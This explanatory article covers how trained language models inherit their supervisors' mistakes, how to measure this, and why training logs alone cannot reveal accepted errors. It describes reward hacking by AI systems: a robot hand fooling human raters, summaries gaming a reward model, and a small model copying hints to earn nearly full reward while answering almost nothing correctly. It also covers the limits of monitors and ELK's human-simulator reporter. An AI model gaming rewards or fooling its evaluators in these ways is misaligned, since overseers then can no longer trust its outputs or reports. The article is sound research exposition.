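# How to tell whether a model has learned a task or copied its supervisor's mistakes

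## How a model comes to copy its supervisor's mistakes

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network reads a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues whatever text it receives, so it may not answer a question it is given. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, write code or solve mathematics problems. This stage requires a source of judgements about which outputs are good, called the *supervisor*, which can be a person, a weaker model, a learned scoring model or a program that checks answers. The model being trained is the *student*.

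Supervisors are sometimes wrong, as when a tired annotator picks the wrong label, an answer key contains a misprint, or a set of software tests misses a bug. Training moves the student towards whatever the supervisor approves, so the student can improve its score either by doing the task well or by reproducing the supervisor's judgements, including the mistaken ones. Most of the judgements are right, so both methods give the same answer on most examples. Where the supervisor errs, a student that copies it scores better than one that does the task correctly. This is because training reduces the loss, which measures distance from the supervisor's signal even where that signal is wrong. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, notes in a blog post that a student could reach a lower loss by modelling its supervisor's inaccuracies along with the task.

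Developers need *gold labels* to tell the two kinds of student apart. These are judgements of correctness that are obtained independently of the supervisor and treated as true. A *trusted test set* is a set of examples with gold labels that developers keep out of training.

### Where the mistakes get in

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, describes a pipeline of fine-tuning on demonstrations, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Mistakes enter differently at each stage.

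In supervised fine-tuning, the student sees inputs paired with outputs, and training raises the probability of those outputs, including any that are wrong. The outputs may be class labels, answers that people wrote, or text from another model. Learning from another model is called distillation, and the supervisor is then usually called the teacher. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, measured how closely students copy a teacher's mistakes. Their models had to score eight items and return the scores as a list. The researchers trained the teachers on data in which about a fifth of the lists stopped after the seventh item, and the teachers then dropped the last item in 19 to 22% of their outputs. Before fine-tuning, the students made this error at most once in 808 outputs. After fine-tuning on text that the teachers had written, they made it 19 to 23 percentage points more often, which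 brought them to about the teachers' own rate.

A student is less certain to copy its teacher's errors when it writes its own answers and the teacher only grades them, token by token. This method is called on-policy distillation. The grade is based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and can be taken in either direction. Within 42 training steps, the students' error rate rose by 13 to 23 points with forward KL and by less than 0.05 points with reverse KL. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to a factor in the reverse-KL update that scales the push towards an output by the probability the student already gives it. If the teacher makes an error with probability q and the student with probability p, the student's log-odds of making it move at roughly 2ηp(1 − p)(logit q − logit p) under reverse KL, where η is the learning rate, and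 at 2η(q − p) under forward KL. For q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, that is about 0.008η against 0.4η. The formula predicts the direction of the results better than their speed. Some students still learned the error under reverse KL when trained for longer, and students that already made it in as few as 0.1 to 0.3% of outputs learned it within the 42 steps.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes it, people usually compare several responses to the same query, developers train a *reward model* to predict which response people prefer, and the student learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Mistakes can arise when people misjudge a response or when the reward model mispredicts their preferences. Participants in the online discussion *and all the shoggoths merely players* give an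 example of each. In a 2017 experiment, a robot hand under training from human ratings ended up between the camera and a ball, where it looked to the raters as if it had grasped the ball. In a 2020 experiment on summarising text, Stiennon and colleagues loosened the penalty that kept the student close to its starting point. The reward model's scores kept climbing, while people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. The reward model apparently gave high scores to tripled question marks and "pls halp".

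Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does away with the learned judge. A program, the *verifier*, compares the student's final answer with a reference or runs its code against tests, and pays a reward of 1 or 0. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this as the removal of a component that could be gamed. That is too generous to the verifier. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and found errors entering at four points:

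- The reference answer may be wrong, as it is for 11% of the solutions in the programming benchmark HumanEval.
- The software may extract the answer badly or run with unsuitable settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted anywhere from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same set of correct rewritten answers.
- The checker or test suite may itself be faulty. On a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an attacker with repeated attempts found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests in 28.5% of cases.
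- The student may have enough access to the verifier to alter it.

Verifiers also differ in the kinds of errors they make. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted). A language model in the same role produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that RLVR has spread from problems with checkable answers to tasks graded against a rubric. Developers therefore rely on model judges more often now.

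Of a verifier's mistakes, a student can copy only the false positives, which are wrong answers that the verifier accepts (*accepted errors*). In the common RLVR algorithms, the student writes several answers to one question, and each answer receives an advantage, (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, so an accepted error counts exactly as much as a correct answer. When the verifier rejects a correct answer, the student learns, at worst, to avoid that way of answering. Unlike a wrong label in a fine-tuning set, a flaw in the verifier has no effect until the student happens to produce an answer that the verifier misjudges.

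### Errors a student can learn and errors it cannot

Whether a supervisor's errors follow a pattern matters more than how often it errs. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of error for RLVR. Errors are *random* if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on anything else about the question or answer. Errors are *systematic* if the question and answer determine them, as when a verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain keyword or any number close enough to the right one. Gupta and Joshi cite a real example, a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger.

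Some arithmetic shows why a model does not copy random errors. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, at random. A right answer then gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still get more reward, and the noise has no pattern the student could exploit to get more. In general, the gap is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, and learning goes in the right direction as long as the gap is positive. Likewise, if an annotator flips one in five yes/no labels at random, the correct label is still the best guess for every item. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down, though under a fixed training budget they can also lower the final accuracy.

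A student can learn a systematic error and apply it to questions it has never seen. In RLVR, the verifier's error rate therefore changes during training, as the student learns to trigger the errors more often or to avoid them. For this reason, Egashira and colleagues track both the average *verifier reward*, which the student optimises, and the average *oracle reward*, which a perfect verifier would have given the same answers. When the verifier reward keeps rising and the oracle reward does not, the student is getting more reward for wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

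Real supervisors make persistent errors, not random ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) criticises studies that test robustness by flipping rewards at random, because the test suites that developers use persistently give wrong results on particular tasks. Not every persistent error generalises, however. A student who memorises a single misprint in an answer key learns no rule to apply to the next question.

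Whether an error counts as a pattern also depends on the student. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the components of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what its student will inherit. The paper constructs two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the larger part of the supervisor's error lies in a direction the student can represent.

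### A thousand yes/no questions

Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes/no questions for which gold labels exist, and gets 800 right. Developers train two students on the supervisor's answers to other questions of the same kind, then test both on these 1,000. Student A gives the supervisor's answer every time. Student B correctly answers 760 of the 800 questions the supervisor got right and 120 of the 200 it got wrong.

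| | Supervisor right (800) | Supervisor wrong (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Student A right | 800 | 0 |
| Student A wrong | 0 | 200 |
| Student B right | 760 | 120 |
| Student B wrong | 40 | 80 |

Student A agrees with the supervisor on all 1,000 questions and is right on 800 of them, or 80%. Student B is right on 880, or 88%. It agrees with the supervisor on the 760 questions that both got right and the 80 that both got wrong, since two wrong answers to a yes/no question must be the same. Its agreement is therefore 84%. A developer who has only the supervisor's labels sees 100% agreement for A and 84% for B, and ships A, the less accurate model. Going back over the training record would not help if it holds only the supervisor's labels, because the developer would still have no independent way to tell which labels are correct.

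The *error imitation rate* is the share of the supervisor's mistakes on held-out examples that the student repeats. It is 200/200 = 100% for A and 80/200 = 40% for B. For yes/no tasks one can recover it from published averages, without the individual answers:

error imitation rate = 1/2 + (agreement − student accuracy) / (2 × (1 − supervisor accuracy))

For B this gives 0.5 + (0.84 − 0.88)/0.4 = 0.4. A student whose agreement with its supervisor is higher than its accuracy therefore repeats more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. The formula doesn't work with more than two possible answers, because the student and supervisor can give different wrong answers. That case requires counting the identical wrong answers.

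The error rate also depends on how the tester generates the answers. The teachers in *ErrOPD* dropped an item in about a fifth of sampled outputs, but their lists were complete when they took the most probable token at every step. Li and colleagues found that testing with the most probable tokens missed the inherited error in one family of students, and they recommend checking sampled outputs as well.

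A more common summary is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced for experiments in which a small model's labels train a larger one. It compares the student with the same model trained on gold labels:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (gold-trained accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

If the gold-trained model reaches 92%, student B has a PGR of (88 − 80)/(92 − 80) = 0.67. Student A has a PGR of 0, as does any student that imitates its supervisor perfectly.

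PGR depends on how many of the supervisor's mistakes a student repairs minus how many new ones it makes, so it should not be read as a measure of copying. For example, student C matches all 800 of the supervisor's correct answers and corrects 80 of its 200 mistakes. C has the same accuracy (88%) and PGR (0.67) as B, but it repeats 60% of the supervisor's mistakes, while B repeats 40%. A student that repairs 40 mistakes and makes 40 new ones has a PGR of 0, so a PGR of 0 does not prove imitation.

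### Shared mistakes and copied mistakes

Student B may not have learned all 80 of the mistakes it shares with the supervisor by copying, because some questions are hard enough that a model that never saw the supervisor's labels would miss them too. Suppose 50 of the gold-trained model's 80 mistakes fall among the 200 questions the supervisor got wrong. The baseline is then 50/200 = 25%. Student B's rate is 80/200 = 40%, and only the 15-point difference, or 30 questions, suggests copying.

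In a forum debate about the 2023 weak-to-strong results, one participant estimated from the published charts that the supervisor was wrong on about 40% of items and that the student repeated about 70% of those mistakes. The participant attributed all of these repeated mistakes, 28% of all items, to overfitting to the supervisor. Another commenter corrected this, replying that there is no reason to expect a student free of overfitting to get all of those items right. Two models can fail on the same item because it is difficult or because they share some quirk. When the supervisor and student are about the same size, a student trained on correct labels is roughly the same model as the supervisor, so none of the shared mistakes can be attributed to copying.

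The objection also applies to overall agreement between student and supervisor, which needs the baseline as much as the error imitation rate does. Burns and colleagues observed that this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, and took that as a sign that students were imitating errors. In the worked example, the gold-trained model copies nothing from the supervisor, yet they agree on 770 questions that both get right and 50 that both get wrong. That is 82% agreement, above the supervisor's 80% accuracy.

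In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained small models to recognise the sprays of particles, called jets, that top quarks leave in a detector. They distilled six teachers into five students and also trained each student on the true labels alone, which is the gold-trained baseline. They then counted the background jets that each teacher wrongly accepted as top quarks. In all 30 teacher-student pairings, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. Where two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had, which shared difficulty cannot easily explain. The distilled students copied these mistakes even though they were also trained on the true labels. Distillation still removed many more mistakes than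 it added.

The baseline gives a rate for a group of questions, so it cannot identify which 30 of B's 80 shared mistakes came from the supervisor. Some of the excess might also come from bad labels making the student worse overall. The questions the supervisor answered correctly offer a partial check. B errs on 5% of them and the gold-trained model on 3.75%, a gap of 1.25 percentage points, compared with 15 on the questions the supervisor got wrong. General decline therefore seems to explain only a small part of the excess, although the questions a supervisor gets wrong are probably harder, and a weakened student would lose more on them. The hardest requirement to meet is the gold-trained model itself, which takes enough gold labels for training as well as testing. As Burns and colleagues acknowledge, those labels do not exist for a task that no person can judge reliably.

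## Theory: why the training record cannot show which errors were copied

In the example of the thousand questions, the developer shipped the worse student because the supervisor's labels were the only evidence available. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that in RLVR, even a log of every answer the student wrote, every reward it received and the model's weights at each step is not enough to distinguish correct answers from accepted errors. The developer must also know something about the task beyond the verifier's verdicts.

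Moya and colleagues sort a student's possible answers into correct answers, accepted errors (which they call hacks) and rejected answers. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. If the student gives a correct answer with probability p_G and an accepted error with probability p_H, its average reward is

p = p_G + p_H

A student that gives 60% correct answers and 20% errors that the supervisor accepts gets a reward of 0.8, and so does a student that gives 10% correct answers and 70% accepted errors. Training raises the sum of the two percentages, but the reward doesn't depend on how that sum is split.

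### How reward rises while correctness falls

Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that p_G = p(1 − q). Over a short stretch of training,

change in p_G = (1 − q) × (change in p) − p × (change in q)

The student's rate of correct answers can fall even as the verifier accepts more of its answers, if the share of accepted answers that are wrong (q) rises enough. Suppose acceptance rises from 70% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 45%. The rate of correct answers then drops from 49% to 44%, but a plot of the reward shows only the ten-point rise in acceptance.

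The analysis uses gradient flow, an idealised form of training that takes infinitely small steps along the exact gradient of the average reward. Under gradient flow the average reward never goes down, so any fall in correctness comes with a rise in reward.

Whether q grows depends on how the groups of answers are connected. All answers come from the same weights, so a change that makes one kind of answer more likely also affects the others. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, that is, the changes in the weights that raise each one fastest. Moya and colleagues show that the log-odds of an accepted error against a correct answer, log(p_H/p_G), change at the rate

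p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The term containing q is called *hack bias*, and it is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common.

The other term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. Suppose a student that writes code starts to pass more tests by paying closer attention to the expected outputs. If this helps it hard-code outputs more than it helps it solve problems, leakage is positive. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough to outweigh hack bias, q shrinks.

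The smallest example has one question and three possible answers, one from each group, with a separate adjustable score for each answer. Here leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so q grows exactly when it is above one half, and whichever accepted answer is ahead increases its lead.

Larger models have other tipping points. Moya and colleagues simulated a problem with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each, starting from an acceptance rate of two thirds. In their main set-up, leakage began at −1 and hack bias at 4q, which puts the initial tipping point at a share of 25%. When errors initially made up 10% of accepted answers, reward and correctness rose together. When the initial share was 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when it was 50%, correctness fell throughout. They then kept the initial share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected answers. The results ranged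 from an early decline in correctness to no decline, so a developer cannot predict the outcome from the initial share of accepted errors alone.

The same thing happened in a language model trained with an ordinary optimiser on sampled answers. Moya and colleagues gave Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, a table for turning the digits 1 and 2 into pairs of digits, and asked it to convert six digits. The right answer had twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but had at least one mistake before them. A student that copied the hint earned the reward without doing the task.

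After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the student's answers to test prompts, up from 69.5%. Only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. The results changed in the same direction in all five training runs, each of which used just 320 sampled answers. A second set of runs from a different starting model ended with 98.8% accepted and 0.5% correct.

The set-up made this outcome likely. Moya and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that included copied hints, so accepted errors (39.1% of answers) outnumbered correct answers before reinforcement learning began. The experiment shows that a model can earn a nearly perfect reward while getting almost no answers right, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

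### Different worlds, identical logs

A rising reward is a crude signal, and a cleverer monitor might find something better in the log. To see why it cannot be sure of doing so, take a question with three possible answers, of which the verifier accepts a and b and rejects c. Its verdicts fit several possible worlds:

| Answer | Verifier | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | accepts | correct | correct | wrong |
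| b | accepts | correct | wrong | correct |
| c | rejects | wrong | wrong | wrong |

If the same training procedure runs in Worlds 1 and 2 with the same starting weights and random choices, it draws the same prompt in both worlds and the student writes the same answer. The verifier gives the same verdict, because its verdict depends on the answer and not on whether the answer is true. The weights then change in the same way, so both runs start the next step with the same weights. By induction, the two logs match at every step.

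A monitor that reads the log must therefore raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither. An alarm in World 1 is false, and the absence of one in World 2 means the monitor has missed the accepted errors. Randomizing the monitor does not help, because its detection rate in World 2 will equal its false-alarm rate in World 1. A longer log does not help either, nor does a log of more questions to the same verifier.

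If the developer already knows that some accepted answers are wrong, that rules out World 1 but leaves Worlds 2 and 3, in which a and b trade places. The logs are again identical, so a deterministic monitor that has to label answer a gives the same label in both worlds and is wrong in exactly one of them. If the monitor uses randomness, its error probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one world it is wrong with probability at least 1/2.

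A developer might not need to identify each error if training could be adjusted so that accepted errors become rarer and correct answers do not. Moya and colleagues call this *selective control*. No adjustment based on the log alone can guarantee it in both World 2 and World 3, because an adjustment computed from the log is the same in both. If it makes b rarer and a more common, it removes errors in World 2 but correct answers in World 3.

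The same argument applies to the usual safeguard, which penalises a student for moving far from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence K. The penalty limits the damage, because the rate of accepted errors can differ from the starting model's rate by at most √(K/2), or ten percentage points when K = 0.02. However, it restricts only how far the student moves, not in which direction. Moya and colleagues give an example, using a related penalty, in which a student has become more accurate than its starting model and the penalty makes it less accurate by pulling it back. Their remedy uses information from outside the log, namely gold labels for a sample of the accepted answers.

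### What the proofs assume

The account of how accepted errors grow idealises training by assuming exact gradient flow, a fixed set of prompts, a fixed verifier and no false negatives. Real verifiers often reject correct answers, which can also lower correctness.

The impossibility proofs still hold if the verifier rejects some correct answers, because allowing these false negatives adds possible worlds without removing the ones that produce identical logs. A change of verifier matters more. If developers add tests halfway through a run, an answer that passes the old tests but fails the new ones provides evidence that the original verifier did not.

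The argument depends most on the assumption that any combination of right and wrong answers is possible among those the checker accepted. Under that assumption, learning whether one answer is correct, even from a gold label, tells us nothing about the others. But real tasks rule out some combinations. If a question has a single correct number and the checker has accepted both 10,000 and 10,001, at least one accepted answer must be wrong, although we can't tell which from the log. We could also detect a checker that errs at random each time it runs, because it would give different verdicts on the same answer.

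For the same reason, the impossibility result does not apply to the Qwen2-0.5B experiment. Its prompts contained the conversion table, so anyone who read the log and understood the task could have worked out the right answers and found the errors. Moya and colleagues make the general point that a monitor may succeed on a particular task, and that knowing what the task requires can rule out the worlds that the proofs rely on.

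The result is therefore best read as showing that a monitor's success depends on assumptions about the task. For example, Moya and colleagues mention a method that measures how much reasoning a model needs before its answer passes the verifier. This method can work if errors that the verifier accepts take less reasoning than correct answers, which is often plausible but cannot be confirmed from the log.

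Pretraining is another possible source of outside knowledge. The log includes the model's weights, and therefore every internal activation computable from them. The proofs hold the starting model fixed and vary the truth. But a real pretrained model has learned from a great deal of text about the world, so its weights may already carry information about which answers are right. To extract that information, developers can train linear probes on the activations or train the model to report what it knows.

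### Training a model to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how training a model to report what it knows can fail. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans involve tampering that would make the camera show a diamond when none is in the vault. To predict the picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. Developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the training answers for situations simple enough for them to judge.

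Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* reports the contents of the predictor's internal state in human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. Where people judge correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ when the tampering is good enough to fool people, because the simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

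This tie exists even if every label is correct. If people make mistakes, it breaks in favour of the simulator, which reproduces them.

Christiano and colleagues hold the truth fixed and compare two possible students, the translator and the simulator, so this tie differs from the one in RLVR, where Moya and colleagues compare two possible truths about a single student. A gold label could separate the translator from the simulator only in a situation that would fool people, and there people cannot supply the label by looking at the video. No number of gold labels for easy situations would break the tie. A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, describes a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical camera footage. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The simulator must give the same answers in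 both, so the proposal is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is really happening.

Christiano and colleagues also look for a property of the reporter itself that training could use to break the tie:

- *Simplicity.* The simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, and the model of human reasoning does not. With a large enough predictor, the simulator is simpler.
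- *Computing time.* The translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to reason afresh. This helps only if the training questions are hard enough to make the simulator's reasoning expensive. Christiano and colleagues consider it one of the more hopeful ideas and leave it open.
- *Independence from the predicted video.* The predictor should work out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show, so training could penalise reporters that wait for the picture. But a thief might disable the camera first and decide later whether to steal. What people will believe is then clear before what is true.
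- *Consistency across situations.* A simulator might describe tampering in one situation and not in a nearly identical one where the signs are harder to see. Against this, a more elaborate bad reporter could aim to look consistent as well.

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. They use these counterexamples to show that the methods are not guaranteed to work, and do not try to estimate how often real training would produce a human simulator.

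They consider mistakes in the labels an easier problem to solve than the tie. If training favoured the translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so when a small enough number were wrong. A reporter that needs only 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The supervisors in the previous section make mistakes far more often than that. To reduce the error rate, they suggest penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, training an AI critic to point out what the person may have missed, and rechecking the few examples that have an outsized influence on the reporter.

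### When a student filters out its teacher's errors

Students sometimes become more accurate than the supervisors whose labels they learn from, so something in training must be able to lead them to the correct answers rather than the supervisor's mistakes. Many theories attribute this to an advantage that the supervisor lacks, such as a larger model, stronger regularisation (a penalty that discourages complicated solutions) or early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a limit on the number of labels can be enough to produce the same effect.

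The teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, each with p coefficients. The teacher learns from noisy examples of the true rule, and the student learns from m new inputs that the teacher has labelled. Both train until they fit their data exactly, and if many solutions fit, they take the one with the smallest coefficients.

If m is at least p, the labels determine every coefficient and the student copies the teacher exactly, errors included. If m is smaller than p, the student recovers only the part of the teacher's coefficients that its m inputs determine and sets the rest to zero, so it loses some of what the teacher had right along with some of the errors. The student is more accurate than the teacher if losing those errors helps more than losing the correct parts hurts.

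Whether the student can beat the teacher depends on how the inputs vary. If they vary equally in every direction, the student keeps the same expected share, m/p, of truth and error, and it cannot beat the teacher. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, the student tends to keep more of what the teacher learned about those directions and less of what it learned about the others. This can help when the teacher's noise dominates in the directions the student loses.

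Zeinalpour and Najafi work out the ranges for inputs whose variance in the i-th direction is i^(−α), as p becomes very large:

- For α between 1 and 2, a student improves on its teacher whenever m is a fixed fraction of p below 1.
- For α from 2 to about 2.4, m must also exceed a critical fraction of p.
- If m stays fixed while p grows, α is below 2 and the teacher has little noise, the student is worse than the teacher until m passes a threshold. The threshold rises as the noise falls. At α = 1.5, halving the variance of the noise roughly quadruples it, because a cleaner teacher has fewer errors to lose and the student pays more for each truth it discards.
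- With a noisier teacher, the helpful values of m can split into two separate ranges.

Throughout these ranges, the student fits all of the teacher's labels exactly, so its training loss is zero whether it ends up better than, worse than or identical to the teacher. The developer knows m, but the thresholds also depend on the teacher's noise, which the developer cannot determine from the student's training data.

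Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more features than the teacher. Whichever is scarcer, labels or features, now determines how much of the teacher's error reaches the student. When labels are scarcer, the student improves only if their number falls within a bounded range. When features are scarcer, the student needs more than a certain number of them to improve, and extra labels help. If both exceed p, the student copies the teacher exactly.

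These results apply to linear models with Gaussian inputs, and nobody has an equivalent of p for a large language model. Some evidence suggests a similar overall pattern in language models. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed a language-model student's advantage over its teacher. More labels from a flawed supervisor may therefore lead to more copying, even when the student is much stronger than the supervisor.

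A bottleneck can only remove information, so it cannot restore something that the teacher never represented. Hara and Hino (2026) analyse this case in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*. They compare a true rule, a teacher and a student, all small neural networks. The true rule depends on a factor that the teacher lacks, just as the quality of an essay might depend on whether its citations exist when the grader never checks them. A number, δ, sets how much the missing factor matters.

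Hara and Hino prove that δ has no effect on how the student learns or on how closely it matches the teacher. The missing factor never enters the training signal, so the learning curve is the same however much the factor matters. But the student's error on the true task rises with δ, and faster when the true rule is more complex. A teacher's random mistakes can average out over many examples, but this omission does not, however long the student imitates.

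They recommend tracking the student's error against the true rule minus its error against the teacher. If the student matches the teacher closely and this gap is large, the error comes from the teacher and a bigger student will not help. If the student cannot match the teacher, it may be too small. The distillation loss can level off in both cases, so the loss curve alone is a poor guide to which problem needs fixing. Measuring the gap requires the true rule or, in practice, gold labels.

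Neither model includes pretraining, so everything the student learns about the task comes from the teacher. In the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, the large students were pretrained on a wide range of text before they were trained on any labels, and may already have learned some of what their supervisors got wrong or left out.

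## Tests on independently labelled examples

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested how much that pretraining helps, and later work on weak supervisors mostly follows their design. They used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They fine-tuned a small model on gold labels to act as the supervisor, then trained a larger model on the labels it produced. For comparison, they trained a copy of the larger model on gold labels. The tasks were 22 language datasets recast as yes/no questions, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and the comparison data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

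The students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely by task. On the language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the supervisor was far weaker, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the two models were close in size. On reward modelling, the only one of the three tasks that is part of ordinary post-training, they usually recovered about 10%.

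### Accuracy can fall before training has used all the data

Burns and colleagues also measured the students' accuracy against gold labels during training. Accuracy typically rose throughout when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, but when the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data). The student had not yet seen any example twice, so memorising individual labels cannot explain the fall. It was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors and applying them to new questions.

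Stopping training at the step with the best gold accuracy raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and by 15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. A developer without gold labels could instead stop when the student best matches held-out labels from the supervisor. On the language tasks, this method gave a PGR 10 points lower than stopping by gold accuracy, so it produced only about a third of the improvement.

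Burns and colleagues call their use of gold labels cheating because they chose the stopping point on the same labels they used to report the result. Choosing the best of many noisy measurements also overstates the gain slightly. A developer can avoid both problems by choosing the stopping point on one set of gold labels and measuring the final model on another.

### Which mistakes the students repeated

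To test for copying directly, Burns and colleagues measured agreement between student and supervisor separately on questions the supervisor got right and questions it got wrong. Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them and were trained without early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of other pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. Part of the trend is probably due to larger models being more accurate in general. A larger model trained on gold labels would also miss fewer of these questions, and the published comparison does not subtract that baseline.

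They then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which on yes/no questions means the student repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

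In an appendix, Burns and colleagues test whether these results depend on the kind of mistake. In one experiment, the students were linear classifiers that took a language model's internal features as input, and the supervisors were classifiers of the same type that could use only some of those features. Each student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly, and it ended up barely more accurate than its supervisor. When the researchers instead used correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, the students became much more accurate than their labels. When they randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that the students could reproduce, the students learned the supervisor's own errors but not the random flips, and finished close to the supervisor's original accuracy.

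In another experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to the end of every prompt and asking the student what it thought. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The students were as capable as before, so a good PGR in the main experiment depended on the supervisor's answers being hard to predict.

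This is why they warn about future models. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may become very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The students in the 2023 experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small language models. Results with model supervisors may therefore understate how readily a student will copy human supervisors.

Later studies have confirmed the main effect more often than they have improved on it. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. The team then tried relabelling the training data with the student's own answers, changing the loss and dropping suspicious-looking labels, but none of these helped consistently. The confidence term outperformed the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the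 average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that results have remained below those of gold-label training across several studies, and proposes using a model's activations to learn which of the supervisor's labels to trust.

### What to put in a trusted test set

Because results varied between datasets, EleutherAI concluded that developers have to check that a model generalises well in each case, using a signal more reliable than the supervisor. In practice, this means building a trusted test set for each task.

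The questions should be a random sample of the inputs the student will receive, because the supervisor will make few mistakes on unusually clean or easy ones. Annotators should answer before they see what the supervisor or the student said, since a plausible wrong answer can persuade them. The set also needs at least two parts, one for decisions during training and one for the final measurement. In their digit-conversion experiment, Moya and colleagues reserved 208 tasks for tracking progress and another 208 for the final test. Burns and colleagues consulted gold labels many times while developing their methods, so they kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets out of development.

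A good sample can still give the wrong answer if the scoring rule excludes the outputs that contain the error. In a study by Li and colleagues, the student models had inherited a habit of leaving the last item off a list. The researchers took 13 groups of checkpoints, each containing a healthy model and a failing one, and picked the checkpoint in each group with the best ranking score on outputs that could be parsed. They picked a failing model 62% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick. When they counted invalid outputs as zero, they never picked a failing model. The percentages are rough because there were only 13 groups, but the first rule clearly failed because it left out exactly the outputs that contained the inherited error.

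### Which questions need gold labels

Gold labels are expensive, but some measurements need far fewer of them than others. The difference in accuracy between student and supervisor can be measured with gold labels only for the questions they answer differently. If each question is scored +1 when only the student is right, −1 when only the supervisor is right, and 0 otherwise, the average score over all questions is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's. When the two give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the score is 0 in either case.

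In the example of the thousand questions, student B and its supervisor disagreed on 160. The student was right on 120 of these and the supervisor on 40, so

accuracy gain = (120 − 40)/1,000 = 8 percentage points
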